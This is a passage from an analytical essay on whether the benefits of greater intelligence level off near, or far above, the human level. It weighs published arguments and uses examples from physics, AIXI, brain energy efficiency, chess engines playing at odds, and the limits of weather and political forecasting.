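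Kelly suggests that people might already be at the maximum, starting from the claim that no physical quantity we know of is infinite. That is a reason to expect a limit somewhere, but not necessarily at the human level. The AI Futures Project compares this sort of reasoning to seeing that the fastest person runs at 25 miles an hour and concluding that this must be the speed of light, which is actually about 27 million times higher.

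### Problems that are too easy or too hard

In *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* (2023), which he introduces as the low-confidence thoughts of a novice, Hanania argues that extra intelligence can be useless when a problem is too easy or too hard. Once you are bright enough to understand that 5 × 5 = 25, being brighter doesn't help you understand it better. His example of a hard problem is how the United States could bring democracy to China. Someone with an IQ of 120 will probably give a more sensible answer than someone with an IQ of 80, but Hanania doubts that an IQ of 160 would add anything. He also argues that no amount of intelligence, at least on the scales we are used to, would persuade Xi Jinping to resign and move to America.

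Only some people can solve the narrow band of problems in between, such as making a discovery in theoretical physics. Hanania thinks we pay far too much attention to this band because it is where people differ, and he suspects that most problems lie outside it.

He may well be right about that, but we can't infer anything from it about minds above the human range. A list of 1,000 problems might include 500 that everybody can solve, 480 that nobody can solve, and 20 that only clever people can solve. The 480 might all be impossible, or perhaps 100 are impossible and a somewhat more capable mind could solve the other 380. Testing every person alive would give the same results in both cases. A chimpanzee that tested other chimpanzees would also find that only a narrow band of problems separates them, with cracking nuts near the top and everything people have built among the problems that are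 too hard.

The band also moves when tools change. In 1900 even a brilliant doctor could do very little for a patient with a severe bacterial infection of the blood. By 1950 a doctor of ordinary ability could often cure it with penicillin. The problem went from too hard for anyone to fairly easy because a few researchers had solved the separate problem of finding, purifying and producing the drug. Very few people could have done that work, but many patients benefited from it. So even a narrow band can contain a large share of what matters.

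Hanania's second reason for thinking that power over the world is out of reach was that societies are too complex to model. Doubling a party from three guests to six raises the number of pairs who might get on or fall out from three to fifteen. A program also can't practise on an exact copy of Chinese politics, as it can with chess, because nobody has one. Hanania gave up most of this argument in a follow-up after reading comments on his piece. One reader pointed out that you can drive from Los Angeles to New York without modelling every other driver, since you need only watch the cars near you. Others persuaded him that a machine could kill people without understanding them well enough to control them.

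He came to prefer Pinker's version, in which brilliance in one field doesn't carry over to others. Albert Einstein proposed a world government as a way to avoid war, and an Einstein who thought a thousand times faster might just have proposed it sooner. The example is a good warning against assuming that a superb physicist would be a superb politician. It is less clear that the warning applies to superintelligence, which is supposed to mean a system more capable than the best people in both fields.

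### Error that no one can remove

Narayanan and Kapoor make the most specific argument of the four in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that many important tasks contain a lot of irreducible error, which limits how well anyone can do them, and that people are "essentially near that limit". The simplest example of irreducible error is a fair coin. However intelligent you are, you will call it correctly half the time, because you don't have the information that would let you do better. They think chess is different because speed matters so much in it, and that few real tasks are like chess.

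Narayanan and Kapoor offer two predictions as tests of their view. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The people in the comparison may work in teams and use simple automated tools. Narayanan and Kapoor aren't sure how much allowance to make for minor human failings, such as poor calibration or impatience. They accept that AI's capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely, but they expect a ceiling on particular tasks.

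Irreducible error looks just like error that nobody has yet learned to reduce. Suppose doctors predict which patients will respond to a drug and are right 70% of the time. They can't tell from that figure why they are wrong about the other 30%. Their errors might be due to chance events in the body, and then no mind could do better. They might have missed a pattern in the patients' records, and then a better reader of the same records could be right more often. Or the response might depend on a gene that nobody has tested for, and then a more capable mind would gain nothing from rereading the records but might think of testing the gene.

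People have missed patterns before. In 2018 researchers at Google reported that a neural network trained on photographs of the back of the eye could tell women's eyes from men's with high accuracy. Eye doctors had studied such photographs for generations without knowing that they could reveal a patient's sex.

The AI Futures Project agrees that some error is irreducible but sees no reason to place the limit at the human level. It doubts that there is such a level, because people differ so much. The best person in a village of 100 will lose to the best in a city of a million, who will lose to the best in the world. Forecasting records have also been broken repeatedly. The group suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor would have put the limit on forecasting accuracy at professional pundits in 1980, at individual "superforecasters" (the unusually accurate amateurs whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock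 identified) in 2010, and at teams of superforecasters in 2020.

This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks that the current best must be the best possible, but a string of broken records doesn't show that there is much left to gain. Runners repeatedly broke the men's 100 metres record between 1968 and 2009, but they lowered it only from 9.95 seconds to 9.58, less than 4%. The AI Futures Project concedes that forecasting is a well-chosen example and that the remaining room for improvement may be small. AI has since reached the top of the field, as the Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, but we would see a narrow win whether AI was about to level off or would go on to far surpass us. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best people.

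Francis Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, extends Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. He accepts that more computing power greatly helps with well-structured problems such as proving theorems, but he thinks a lack of reliable information soon limits what extra reasoning can achieve in predicting societies, markets or the weather. Crime statistics can show roughly where and when crime is likely, but no mind could use them to work out who will commit which crime at what moment, because that depends on moment-to-moment feelings and circumstances that nobody records. Such predictions therefore have a ceiling, which better data would raise. This doesn't show that people already make the best use of the data they have.

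Heylighen also argues that an AI could never work through all the possible consequences of its plans. If a chess player has about 30 moves to choose from at each of 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰ possible sequences, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. But chess programs easily beat people, though neither examines every sequence. The calculation rules out perfect planning by exhaustive search, but it doesn't rule out planning much better than ours.

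Narayanan and Kapoor have put more weight on a different argument since then. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, summarises their thesis as a claim about the long chain of causes between what AI can do and what happens in society. They wrote that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. In a November 2026 essay, they and Rishi Bommasani wrote that human and organisational change will set the pace more than progress in capabilities will. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, although they see a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that AI agents had produced.

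None of this contradicts the claim about irreducible error, but that claim is compatible with very large returns in the end. Narayanan told the political scientist Yascha Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, that he expects AI to transform the world over decades rather than months or years. That is a claim about how quickly the gains will arrive. If AI does worse than people at open-ended research, the most likely explanation is that it isn't good enough yet, since people have shown that better results are possible.

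### Large gains without better reasoning

Smith takes a middle position. He thinks people may already be close to the best that any mind could do at drawing conclusions from scanty evidence and exercising judgement. He writes that the mathematician Terence Tao seems superhuman when he talks about mathematics, but would sound like any fairly smart person when discussing where to have lunch, and that perhaps nobody can be much better than that at choosing lunch. But the Noahpinion essay also gives three reasons why AI could bring huge gains.

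The first is that we can make more artificial intelligence. The number of human minds depends on birth rates, which are falling, while a country can build more data centres and robots by reinvesting part of what it produces. Smith compares this to discovering how to manufacture more land in any city. Such gains are consistent with Chollet's view, because a million extra workers of ordinary ability would add a great deal to what a country can do even if making each of them cleverer added nothing.

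Smith's second reason concerns knowledge that nobody has written down. According to Smith, nobody knows how Zeiss makes its mirrors, not even the people who work there. The skill consists of countless small tricks spread among its employees, many of whom don't realise they are using them. Over four decades, Chinese companies have built up similar tricks for refining rare earths, so foreign competitors can't quickly match their costs. Smith imagines a refinery whose workers wear cameras and sensor gloves. An AI could combine the recordings, suggest hundreds of small changes to the process, and learn from the ones that worked.

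Narayanan and Kapoor also start from the fact that much of what organisations know is unwritten, but they draw nearly the opposite conclusion. They expect AI to have to learn this knowledge separately in each industry, and sometimes in each company, with privacy rules and commercial secrecy in the way. The two accounts differ mostly over how willing companies will be to record their work. Even in Smith's refinery, though, somebody has to try each suggestion on real equipment. If each trial takes a week, an AI that chooses its trials well might need 20 instead of 200, but it won't make each trial shorter.

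The third reason is what Smith calls "cloud laws", patterns that technology could exploit but are too complicated for any person to grasp or explain. Researchers spent decades looking for simple rules behind human language and made little progress. Language models now produce fluent text, although nobody can state the rules they follow. Smith wonders whether economies, plasmas and turbulent air might be similar. If so, he says, Chollet is wrong to think that groups of people with older tools could keep up, because people have to simplify their ideas to share them.

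Language may be an unusually favourable case. People had already mastered it and had left trillions of words for a machine to learn from, whereas nobody has mastered turbulence. Some of Smith's candidates may also turn out to be chaotic, so that tiny measurement errors grow until a forecast is useless. Protein folding is probably better evidence for cloud laws than language is, since no person could predict it.

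Smith says these gains would depend only on AI's ability, as a computer, to handle enormous amounts of data, not on how smart it is compared with a person. That depends partly on how intelligence is defined. If intelligence is the ability to solve problems across many kinds of task, a machine that keeps finding usable patterns where the best teams of people find none is more intelligent than they are. Copying AI systems could make us richer even if returns level off at the human level, whereas cloud laws, if there are many, would mean that returns don't level off there.

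## The view that returns level off, but far above the human level

A machine could become far more capable than people and still meet limits that no further intelligence would remove. Genewein and colleagues take this view, writing that a superintelligence would be "neither omniscient nor omnipotent", and Ord writes the same of a perfect reasoner. But Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop improving at or near the human level, at least if we count large groups of AI systems working together, because the advantages of digital minds grow with computing power. Language models can already take in several books in seconds, and faster computers would widen that lead over human readers.

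Anyone who holds this view has to show both that returns to intelligence level off and that they do so far above the human level. It is much easier to show that they level off.

### Limits on any mind

Genewein and colleagues list six sources of limits: physics, the pace of real time, the difficulty of manipulating matter, gaps in what anyone can observe, computational complexity, and logic.

Some physical limits apply to thinking itself. No signal travels faster than light, so a message takes at least 67 milliseconds to get halfway round the world, and the reply takes as long again. For a machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person, that round trip is like a 22-minute wait, so a mind spread across the planet would have to work more like a committee than a single brain. Physics also limits how much information a space can hold with a given amount of energy. For an object with the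 size and mass of a brain, the limit is about 10⁴² bits, while a large hard drive holds about 10¹⁴.

No program can tell, for every possible program, whether that program will ever stop running. For some kinds of mathematical problem, the work needed also seems to grow exponentially with the problem's size. But these limits usually concern the worst case, or all cases at once. For example, programmers often prove that a particular program will stop.

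Other limits concern how a mind can test and use its ideas. If a simulation of a living body or an economy isn't accurate enough, someone has to experiment on the real thing and wait for it to respond. Building anything takes time and energy, and some arrangements of matter that we can describe may be impossible to make.

A mind also can't know what the evidence available to it leaves open. In his 2026 essay *Universal Limits on Intelligence*, Reginald Raye points out that observation alone can't distinguish some causes, however much data there is. Suppose hospital records show that people who sleep badly are more often depressed. Poor sleep may cause depression, depression may cause poor sleep, or something else may cause both. If all three accounts predict exactly the same records, a superintelligence with only those records can't tell which is true. Somebody has to change how people sleep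 and see what happens. Much of the past is also out of reach, such as the contents of a letter that burned centuries ago and left no usable trace.

Hardly anyone disputes limits of this kind, but they don't show how far above the human level the ceiling on practical power is. They would hold whether it were slightly above the best human scientists or a million times higher. Raye still concludes that there is "a great deal of room above us", mainly because a machine could make better use of the computers we already have and wouldn't get tired or forget what it was doing. Those are reasons to expect a machine to outperform us, but they don't show by how much.

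### The best possible agent

Marcus Hutter, a co-author of the Google DeepMind report, devised AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible Legg–Hutter score. AIXI is the most precise description yet of a mind at the upper limit of intelligence.

AIXI learns by Solomonoff induction. It assigns a weight to each world that a computer could simulate, and the weight halves with every extra bit in the shortest program that produces that world. It picks the action that leads to the most reward over time, on a weighted average across the worlds that fit its observations.

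The Legg–Hutter score uses the same weights:

score = Σ 2⁻ᴷ × V

The sum runs over all the worlds. K is the length in bits of the shortest program for a world, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there. A specialist can still beat AIXI at a particular task.

Even AIXI has to learn by observing. Suppose three programs fit everything it has seen so far, and they are 10, 12 and 15 bits long. Their weights are in the ratio 32 to 8 to 1, so AIXI gives them probabilities of about 78%, 20% and 2%. If the longest program is the true one, AIXI starts out giving the truth a probability of only about 2%. Thinking for longer doesn't help, because it has already drawn every conclusion the evidence supports. It has to see something that the shorter programs failed to predict. AIXI will run an experiment whenever it expects the knowledge to bring enough extra reward later.

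Nobody can build AIXI, since no real computer can carry out Solomonoff induction. Genewein and colleagues note that computer scientists have written approximations that are guaranteed to improve with more computing power, but the crude ones need enormously more of it for each small gain. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* (2015) shows how impractical blind search would be by citing an estimate that the universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations so far, or about 2⁴⁰⁰. Even if testing a program took only one operation, a search using all of those operations would have covered only programs of up to about 400 bits, the length of fifty characters of ordinary text. People routinely write much longer working programs because they don't search blindly.

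AIXI's score is an upper limit on intelligence as Legg and Hutter measure it, but a poor guide to practical power. A task that takes 400 bits to specify has a weight in the score of less than one part in 10¹²⁰. Curing Alzheimer's disease almost certainly takes many more bits to specify, since it involves the details of human bodies, so two agents that differed only in whether they could cure it would have nearly identical scores. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge a similar objection, that average performance across all computable worlds may not be what matters in ours.

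### Where a real machine might stop

Real machines may stop improving far below AIXI's level. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling, beginning with the limits of intelligence itself. A perfect reasoner would still need experiments, couldn't predict everything that chaotic systems or other agents will do, and would lose some games. In Connect Four, for example, the player who moves first can always win, so even a perfect player who moves second will lose to anyone who knows the winning moves.

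A given amount of matter and energy can also support only a limited amount of intelligence. The Sun is one of about 200 billion stars in the galaxy. A civilisation that spread outwards at a constant speed would reach at most eight times as many stars each time it doubled its travelling time, which is far slower than exponential growth. A mind that used the whole galaxy might be more intelligent than one that used a single star, but nobody could build it for a very long time.

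The remaining four ceilings are lower. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may make poor use of the chips it runs on. The training data may lack information on many subjects, especially skills that people can't put into words. The first AI systems to improve themselves may have flaws that stop progress before it reaches any of these limits.

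Of the six ceilings, only the limits of intelligence itself restrict what intelligence can achieve, while the other five concern how intelligent a machine can become. Ord warns that people sometimes tacitly assume an intelligence explosion would end only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then treat the resulting machine as all-knowing or perfectly rational. If the explosion ended earlier, the machine could be much less capable, and machines built in different ways might stop at different levels.

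The training data ceiling could be low. Genewein and colleagues discuss co-author Alexander Lerchner's argument that AI systems trained mostly on what people have written may be unable to go beyond human concepts. They imagine training a modern language model on as much text as today, but with only the science known before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism to build on.

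This seems plausible, but people needed more than two centuries and many observations to get from Newton to Einstein, so a model's failure to do it from old books would not show that it reasons worse than we do. AI's recent successes don't settle the matter either. The DeepMind report mentions OpenAI's 2026 proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force. That result went beyond what any mathematician had established, but mathematicians had already supplied the concepts needed to state it. Even if Lerchner is right, his argument applies to only one way of training AI. The report suggests that systems that learn by interacting with the world might get past this barrier, and that large groups of AIs might outdo people without doing so.

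### How much computing a brain's power could buy

One of the physical limits is easy to compare with a brain. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information always releases a minimum amount of heat, which depends only on the temperature. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, the minimum is:

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × ln 2 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules

A brain uses about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, which is enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

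Nobody knows how much computing the brain does. Joseph Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts for a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He concluded that 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match what the brain can do, given the right software. He found estimates from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ below 10%. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts the brain at about 10¹⁶ operations a second.

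An arithmetic operation usually erases several bits, so we can't compare these figures directly with the number of erasures. If each operation erases 10 bits, 20 watts allows 7 × 10²⁰ operations a second, 700,000 times Carlsmith's central figure.

*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) puts the brain much closer to the minimum. It estimates that the brain performs up to 6.24 × 10¹⁸ operations a second and assumes that each one erases 128 bits, which would take at least 2.37 watts at body temperature. The paper attributes only about 3 watts of the brain's power to computing and communication, so it concludes that the brain uses just 1.26 times the minimum. The factor in the table's last row is larger because the table applies all the estimates to the full 20 watts.

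| Source of estimate | Operations per second | Bits erased per operation | How many times more 20 watts would allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, low | 10¹³ | 10 | 70 million |
| Open Philanthropy, central | 10¹⁵ | 10 | 700,000 |
| *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* | 10¹⁶ | 10 | 70,000 |
| Open Philanthropy, high | 10¹⁷ | 10 | 7,000 |
| *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* | 6.24 × 10¹⁸ | 128 | 9 |

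The estimate in the last row is probably much too low. The 128-bit figure comes from how ordinary computers store numbers to about sixteen digits, and neurons are too noisy to need nearly that much precision. With 10 bits per operation, even the paper's own count of operations would leave room for about 110 times as many.

The energy that neurons use also suggests that the brain is far from the physical limit on efficiency. According to *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020), a single spike uses enough energy to erase nearly eight billion bits at the theoretical minimum. If a spike passes a few bits to each of ten thousand other neurons, it uses over a hundred thousand times the minimum energy. Some of that excess may be unavoidable. *Brain Efficiency* also counts the energy needed to move data along wires, which puts the brain much closer to the limit,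 but *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* argues that this analysis is flawed.

Landauer's limit may not be the final one, because it applies only to erasing information. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020) discusses reversible computing, which aims to use steps that can be run backwards and so need not erase anything. *Ultimate Intelligence Part II* gives a far looser limit from quantum mechanics, about 3.3 × 10³³ operations per joule. On 20 watts, that would be nearly 7 × 10³⁴ operations a second, about ten trillion times the number of erasures Landauer's principle allows. So the room for improvement over the brain might be a factor of nine or more than 10¹⁹, depending on which estimate and which limit we choose. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) calls limits on the scale of Landauer's "conceptual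 yardsticks far beyond current hardware", which seems about right.

Stiefel and Coggan (2023) argued for a much lower ceiling based on energy use. In *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence*, they described current chips as a significant and perhaps insurmountable barrier to superintelligence, because chips use far more energy than brains for the same work and a superintelligence would have to outdo a large population rather than one person. But in Ord's terms this is a limit of the hardware, and it might be raised. By the figures in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence*, a transistor uses about 3,500 times Landauer's minimum each time it switches. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better algorithms also reduce the computing needed to run an AI system of fixed ability about threefold each year, or 27-fold over three years.

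### What the extra computing would buy

If engineers closed the whole gap, they would have a machine that, on Carlsmith's central estimate, did 700,000 times as much computing as a brain on the same power. How much more could it achieve?

If a system with 700,000 times as much computing power played chess by checking every possible sequence of moves, with about 30 options at each turn, it could look roughly four moves further ahead, because 30⁴ is 810,000. If it designed a device by trying every combination of yes-or-no choices, it could handle about 19 more choices. If it checked a list of molecules one at a time, it could check 700,000 times as many. If it had already picked the best molecule and was waiting for the results of a five-year clinical trial, the extra computing power would not help.

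The same increase in computing can therefore be worth very little or a great deal, depending on the task and the method the machine uses. Chess programs don't check every sequence of moves, so they gain much more from extra computing than four moves. A small gap also wouldn't show that the returns end near the human level, since human brains are only about three times as heavy as chimpanzee brains.

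### Would the limits stop anyone from curing ageing?

Genewein and colleagues admit that their list of limits doesn't make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could achieve a particular feat, such as curing ageing, simulating a whole human brain, or restoring the climate and biodiversity of pre-industrial times.

Curing ageing is an example of the problem, because someone could accept all six kinds of limit and still not know whether people will ever live to 500. The speed of light doesn't prevent a cure, since nothing in the body has to move anywhere near that fast. The energy needed to erase information doesn't prevent one either, since cells already repair themselves on the energy in our food. A trial of a treatment might last decades because it has to run in real time, but a slow trial can still succeed. Incomplete knowledge of the body might make a cure impossible to find,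 or might only mean that we need better measurements.

Genewein and colleagues say that proofs of what a superintelligence can't do may be "somewhat vacuous in practice". They are sure, for instance, that it could never play provably perfect chess, but it could play well enough that this wouldn't matter. To rule out a useful result, we would need to know both that a problem is hard and that it has no good approximate solution. Theorists know much less about whether good approximations exist. For many problems, the only way to learn how good an approximation can get, and how much computing it takes, may be to find it and run it.

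Living things are sometimes better evidence of what is possible than general limits are. Bowhead whales far outlive us, and hydras, tiny freshwater animals, have shown no sign of ageing in years-long laboratory studies. Each example shows that physics allows more than medicine has achieved, though neither proves that doctors could do the same for people.

Showing that ageing has no cure would require an argument about ageing in particular. The biologists Paul Nelson and Joanna Masel offered one in 2017, arguing that an animal with many cells must age because its cells compete with one another. If the body removes its sluggish cells, the fast-growing ones that cause cancer take over, and if it holds back the fast-growing cells, the sluggish ones build up. Hydras seem to be a counterexample, because they have many cells but show little sign of ageing. The argument also describes a body left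 to itself, and a superintelligence might find a way to replace both kinds of cell from outside.

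## How much better than people prediction, persuasion and play can become

For most kinds of work, nobody knows how far a mind could surpass people. Games are easier to judge because they have exact rules and clear results. People can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, but chess leaves a great deal of room above the human level. For about twenty years, even world champions have been unable to compete on equal terms with the best chess programs, called engines.

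Chess engines may now play almost as well as possible. For *Stockfish plays practically perfect chess from 120 + 1.2*, a chess enthusiast named Jouni ran 100-game matches between two versions of Stockfish, a leading engine. When each side had one minute for the whole game plus a fraction of a second per move, 98% of the games were draws. With two minutes, all of them were. In the world championship final for correspondence chess, players have days to think and may consult engines. *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2026) shows that 54% of the games in the final had finished by August 2026, all in draws.

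Organisers of chess engine championships get more decisive games by choosing the opening moves, usually ones that favour one side. Even so, 47% of the games in the 2025 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship were draws, according to My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025).

These results suggest that chess is a draw with best play, and that top engines rarely make a losing mistake from the normal starting position. They don't prove this, because two similar engines could overlook the same mistakes. If both are true, a player far more intelligent than Stockfish would still draw nearly every game against it. Chess would then be a clear case of returns that level off far above the human level.

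### Winning without a rook

In an odds game, an engine starts without one or more of its pieces, so we can see how much material its skill can make up for. An ordinary game can't show how much better than people the engine is, because a win counts the same however easy it was.

Volunteers have built bots for odds games from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source neural-network chess engine. A developer explains in Kaufman's thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that they train the network on games in which it starts a piece down against other networks that imitate people, so it learns which moves people tend to miss. An ordinary engine assumes perfect replies, so when it is a rook down it rates every move as losing and has little basis for choosing the tricky ones.

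The results below come from Kaufman's *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Hikaru Nakamura is one of the world's best players of fast chess. In blitz, each player has about three minutes for the game plus a second or two per move, and in bullet even less. In the classical games, the human players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela still played at blitz speed.

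| What Leela gave up | Opponents | Speed | Leela's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | Blitz | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50, average rating 2714 | Blitz | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | Strong club players and masters, average rating 2166 | Classical | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
| Two knights | Mostly players aged 12 or 13 | Classical | 1 win, 3 draws, 1 loss |
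| Queen, in return for a knight | Felix Xie, an international master | Blitz | Won 32–25 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, a grandmaster rated over 2700 at blitz | Blitz | Lost 14–20 |
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet | Drew the match |

Leela's results depend heavily on how long its opponents have to think. Over 60 moves, a player has about five minutes at blitz and two hours in classical chess, 24 times as long. Playing without a rook, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 at blitz but only 2321 in the classical games, so the extra time was worth nearly 600 rating points to its opponents.

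According to estimates on Leela Chess Zero's website, a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 would break even against Leela in classical chess if Leela started without a knight. An international master rated about 2400 would break even if Leela started without a rook, and an established adult player rated about 2000 would break even if it started without both knights.

Leela wins by keeping the position complicated until its opponents make mistakes, and its skill stops helping when it has too few pieces to do that. In Jerusalem, everyone who beat it at rook odds had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by Stockfish, and some people lost with accuracies above 90%. In a comment on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, someone who had played only about fifteen ordinary games of chess described beating Leela, after several failed attempts, when it started without its bishops and knights. Once Leela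 had few pieces left, this player could check every move it might make.

A player with an extra rook who made no serious mistakes would win every game of chess, however intelligent the opponent. According to the same discussion of *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, thinking for longer even made the bots play worse until recently. When they searched more than about a thousand positions, they stopped setting traps because they found the right replies to them.

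So a large advantage in skill can make up for a large disadvantage in resources, but only against an opponent who makes mistakes. This is a good reason not to assume that people would win a conflict with a more capable machine just because they started with more resources. It matters less in science, where there is usually no opponent to outwit and where, for example, a chemist's skill can't make a molecule bind to a protein that it doesn't fit.

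### How far ahead anyone could forecast the weather

Weather forecasters measure the current atmosphere and calculate how it will change. The atmosphere is chaotic, so two almost identical starting states soon develop into different weather. If errors double every two days, and a forecast is useless once its errors are 32 (2⁵) times as large as the initial measurement errors, the forecast lasts for five doublings, or ten days.

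If measurements become a thousand times better, the errors have to grow a thousandfold just to get back to where they used to start. That takes about ten doublings, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024, so the forecast lasts about 20 days longer. Measurements a million times better would add about 40 days. In general:

extra days = 2 × log₂(improvement in measurement)

On this account, the returns to better measurement never level off, but they diminish so steeply that a forecast for a particular day next year would need measurements over 10⁵³ times more accurate, which no instrument could provide.

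In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued that there might be a limit to how far ahead weather can be forecast, however good the measurements. Errors in small features, such as gusts and individual clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones, such as storms, and then spread to the larger features. Better instruments remove errors in ever smaller features, but each improvement extends the forecast by less, because the errors that remain grow even faster. Suppose the first improvement adds eight days, the next adds four, then two, then one, and so on. The total would never exceed 16 days, however many improvements were made.

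Physics-based weather simulations behave much as Lorenz expected. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the tiniest errors in them grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, so shrinking those errors further extends the forecast by less and less time.

Meteorologists have long put the limit of weather prediction at about two weeks. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this figure to a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, who extrapolated from an early computer model in which errors doubled every five days. Edward Lorenz later accepted that his own model left out processes that matter for estimating the real limit. In newer simulations, the limit is about 15 to 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them.

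### Looking for a better starting point

Vonich and Hakim tested the two-week limit with GraphCast, a Google DeepMind forecasting model trained on weather from 1979 to 2015. They took a standard reconstruction of the atmosphere at some moment in 2020, ran GraphCast from it, and compared the forecast with what had happened. Then they calculated how a small change to each number in the starting state would affect the error, adjusted the numbers to reduce it, and ran the forecast again. They repeated this up to a hundred times for the first two days of weather, then did the same for longer and longer periods.

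They did this for 732 starting times, two for each day of the year. After ten days, the adjusted forecasts' squared error was on average 86% lower than the originals', and at least 77% lower in every case. For 61 of these times, they fitted the adjustments to 32 days of weather. Those forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by a common standard, and were still measurably better than the originals at 33 days. The adjustments were about as large as typical errors in our knowledge of the atmosphere.

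Vonich and Hakim had to know the later weather to find the right starting state, so they could not use this method to forecast. But they argued that it showed such starting states exist. If so, anyone who measured the weather well enough might be able to predict it a month ahead.

But the adjustments may have made up for GraphCast's faults instead of correcting errors in the measurements. To check, Vonich and Hakim gave the same adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, an AI model with a different design. The adjustments cut GraphCast's error four days ahead by 62%, but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%. Part of the difference may be because Pangu-Weather can't use all of the adjusted data.

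GraphCast also lacks the fast growth of small errors that Lorenz's argument depends on. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute its absence in AI weather models to training data that leave out small, fast features. Pangu-Weather has versions that step forward a day or an hour at a time. The one-day version showed no such growth and gave skilful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the one-hour version began to show something like it and stayed skilful for only 2.0 days.

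Vonich and Hakim had a good reply to this sort of objection. Their forecasts followed the real atmosphere, which contains gusts and clouds. If small errors always ruined forecasts of large-scale weather within two weeks, no starting state should have worked for a month. But the reply fails if the adjustments to the starting state encoded what was going to happen. This is a serious possibility, because there were millions of numbers to adjust and the outcome was already known.

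Vonich and Hakim are now less confident that their earlier 30-day result reveals a longer limit to weather prediction. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they left the starting state alone and adjusted GraphCast itself to fit each stretch of weather. This reduced the error over ten days by 76%, compared with 79% from adjusting the starting state. Adjusting the model separately for each day reduced it by 87%. They say it is unclear where real improvement ends and overfitting begins.

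They also tried keeping only the changes to the starting state that improved Pangu-Weather's forecasts as well. These changes reduced GraphCast's error by 31% and Pangu-Weather's by 21%. Some of the original gain therefore probably came from a more accurate description of the atmosphere, though the two models may share some faults. The two-week limit is less certain than it was before 2025, but nobody has shown that it is wrong.

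In practice, detailed weather forecasts still reach only about two weeks ahead. Lehmann, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?*, ran nine AI models for a simulated year and found that models which do very well for up to 15 days often become unstable after that. Dong and Mengaldo (2026), in *S2S-JEPA*, trained a model to predict only the slowly changing parts of the weather. It roughly matched the best physics-based system beyond two weeks, and beat it on several measures five to six weeks ahead.

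Meteorologists with supercomputers had not reached the limit of weather forecasting. AI models now beat the best physics-based models on many common measures while using far less computing power. This surprised people, because Lorenz and others had doubted that anyone could forecast well just by learning from past weather. One estimate put the data required at 10³⁰ years, but about 40 years was enough.

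Hassanzadeh and colleagues think the coarse training data are much of the reason. In a simplified atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones, an AI model trained only on the slow variables, at widely spaced times, predicted them about seven times more accurately than one trained on the full data. It learned the average effect of the fast variables without tracking them. The old estimate assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day that closely resembled today, so it didn't apply to a method nobody had tried yet.

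Still, it seems that weather forecasts could be extended by days or weeks rather than years, and much of that gain depends on better measurements. A superintelligence might design the instruments, but someone would still have to deploy them in the atmosphere and the ocean.

### Forecasting elections and wars

Researchers often grade forecasts of political events by the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

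Even a perfect forecaster won't usually score zero. Suppose that all the available information, used as well as possible, gives each of many events an 80% chance. The best average score anyone can expect is then:

0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16

If the information instead supported a probability of 95%, the best score would be about 0.05. Nobody knows the best possible score on a real set of questions, so we can't tell from a score alone how close a forecaster is to it.

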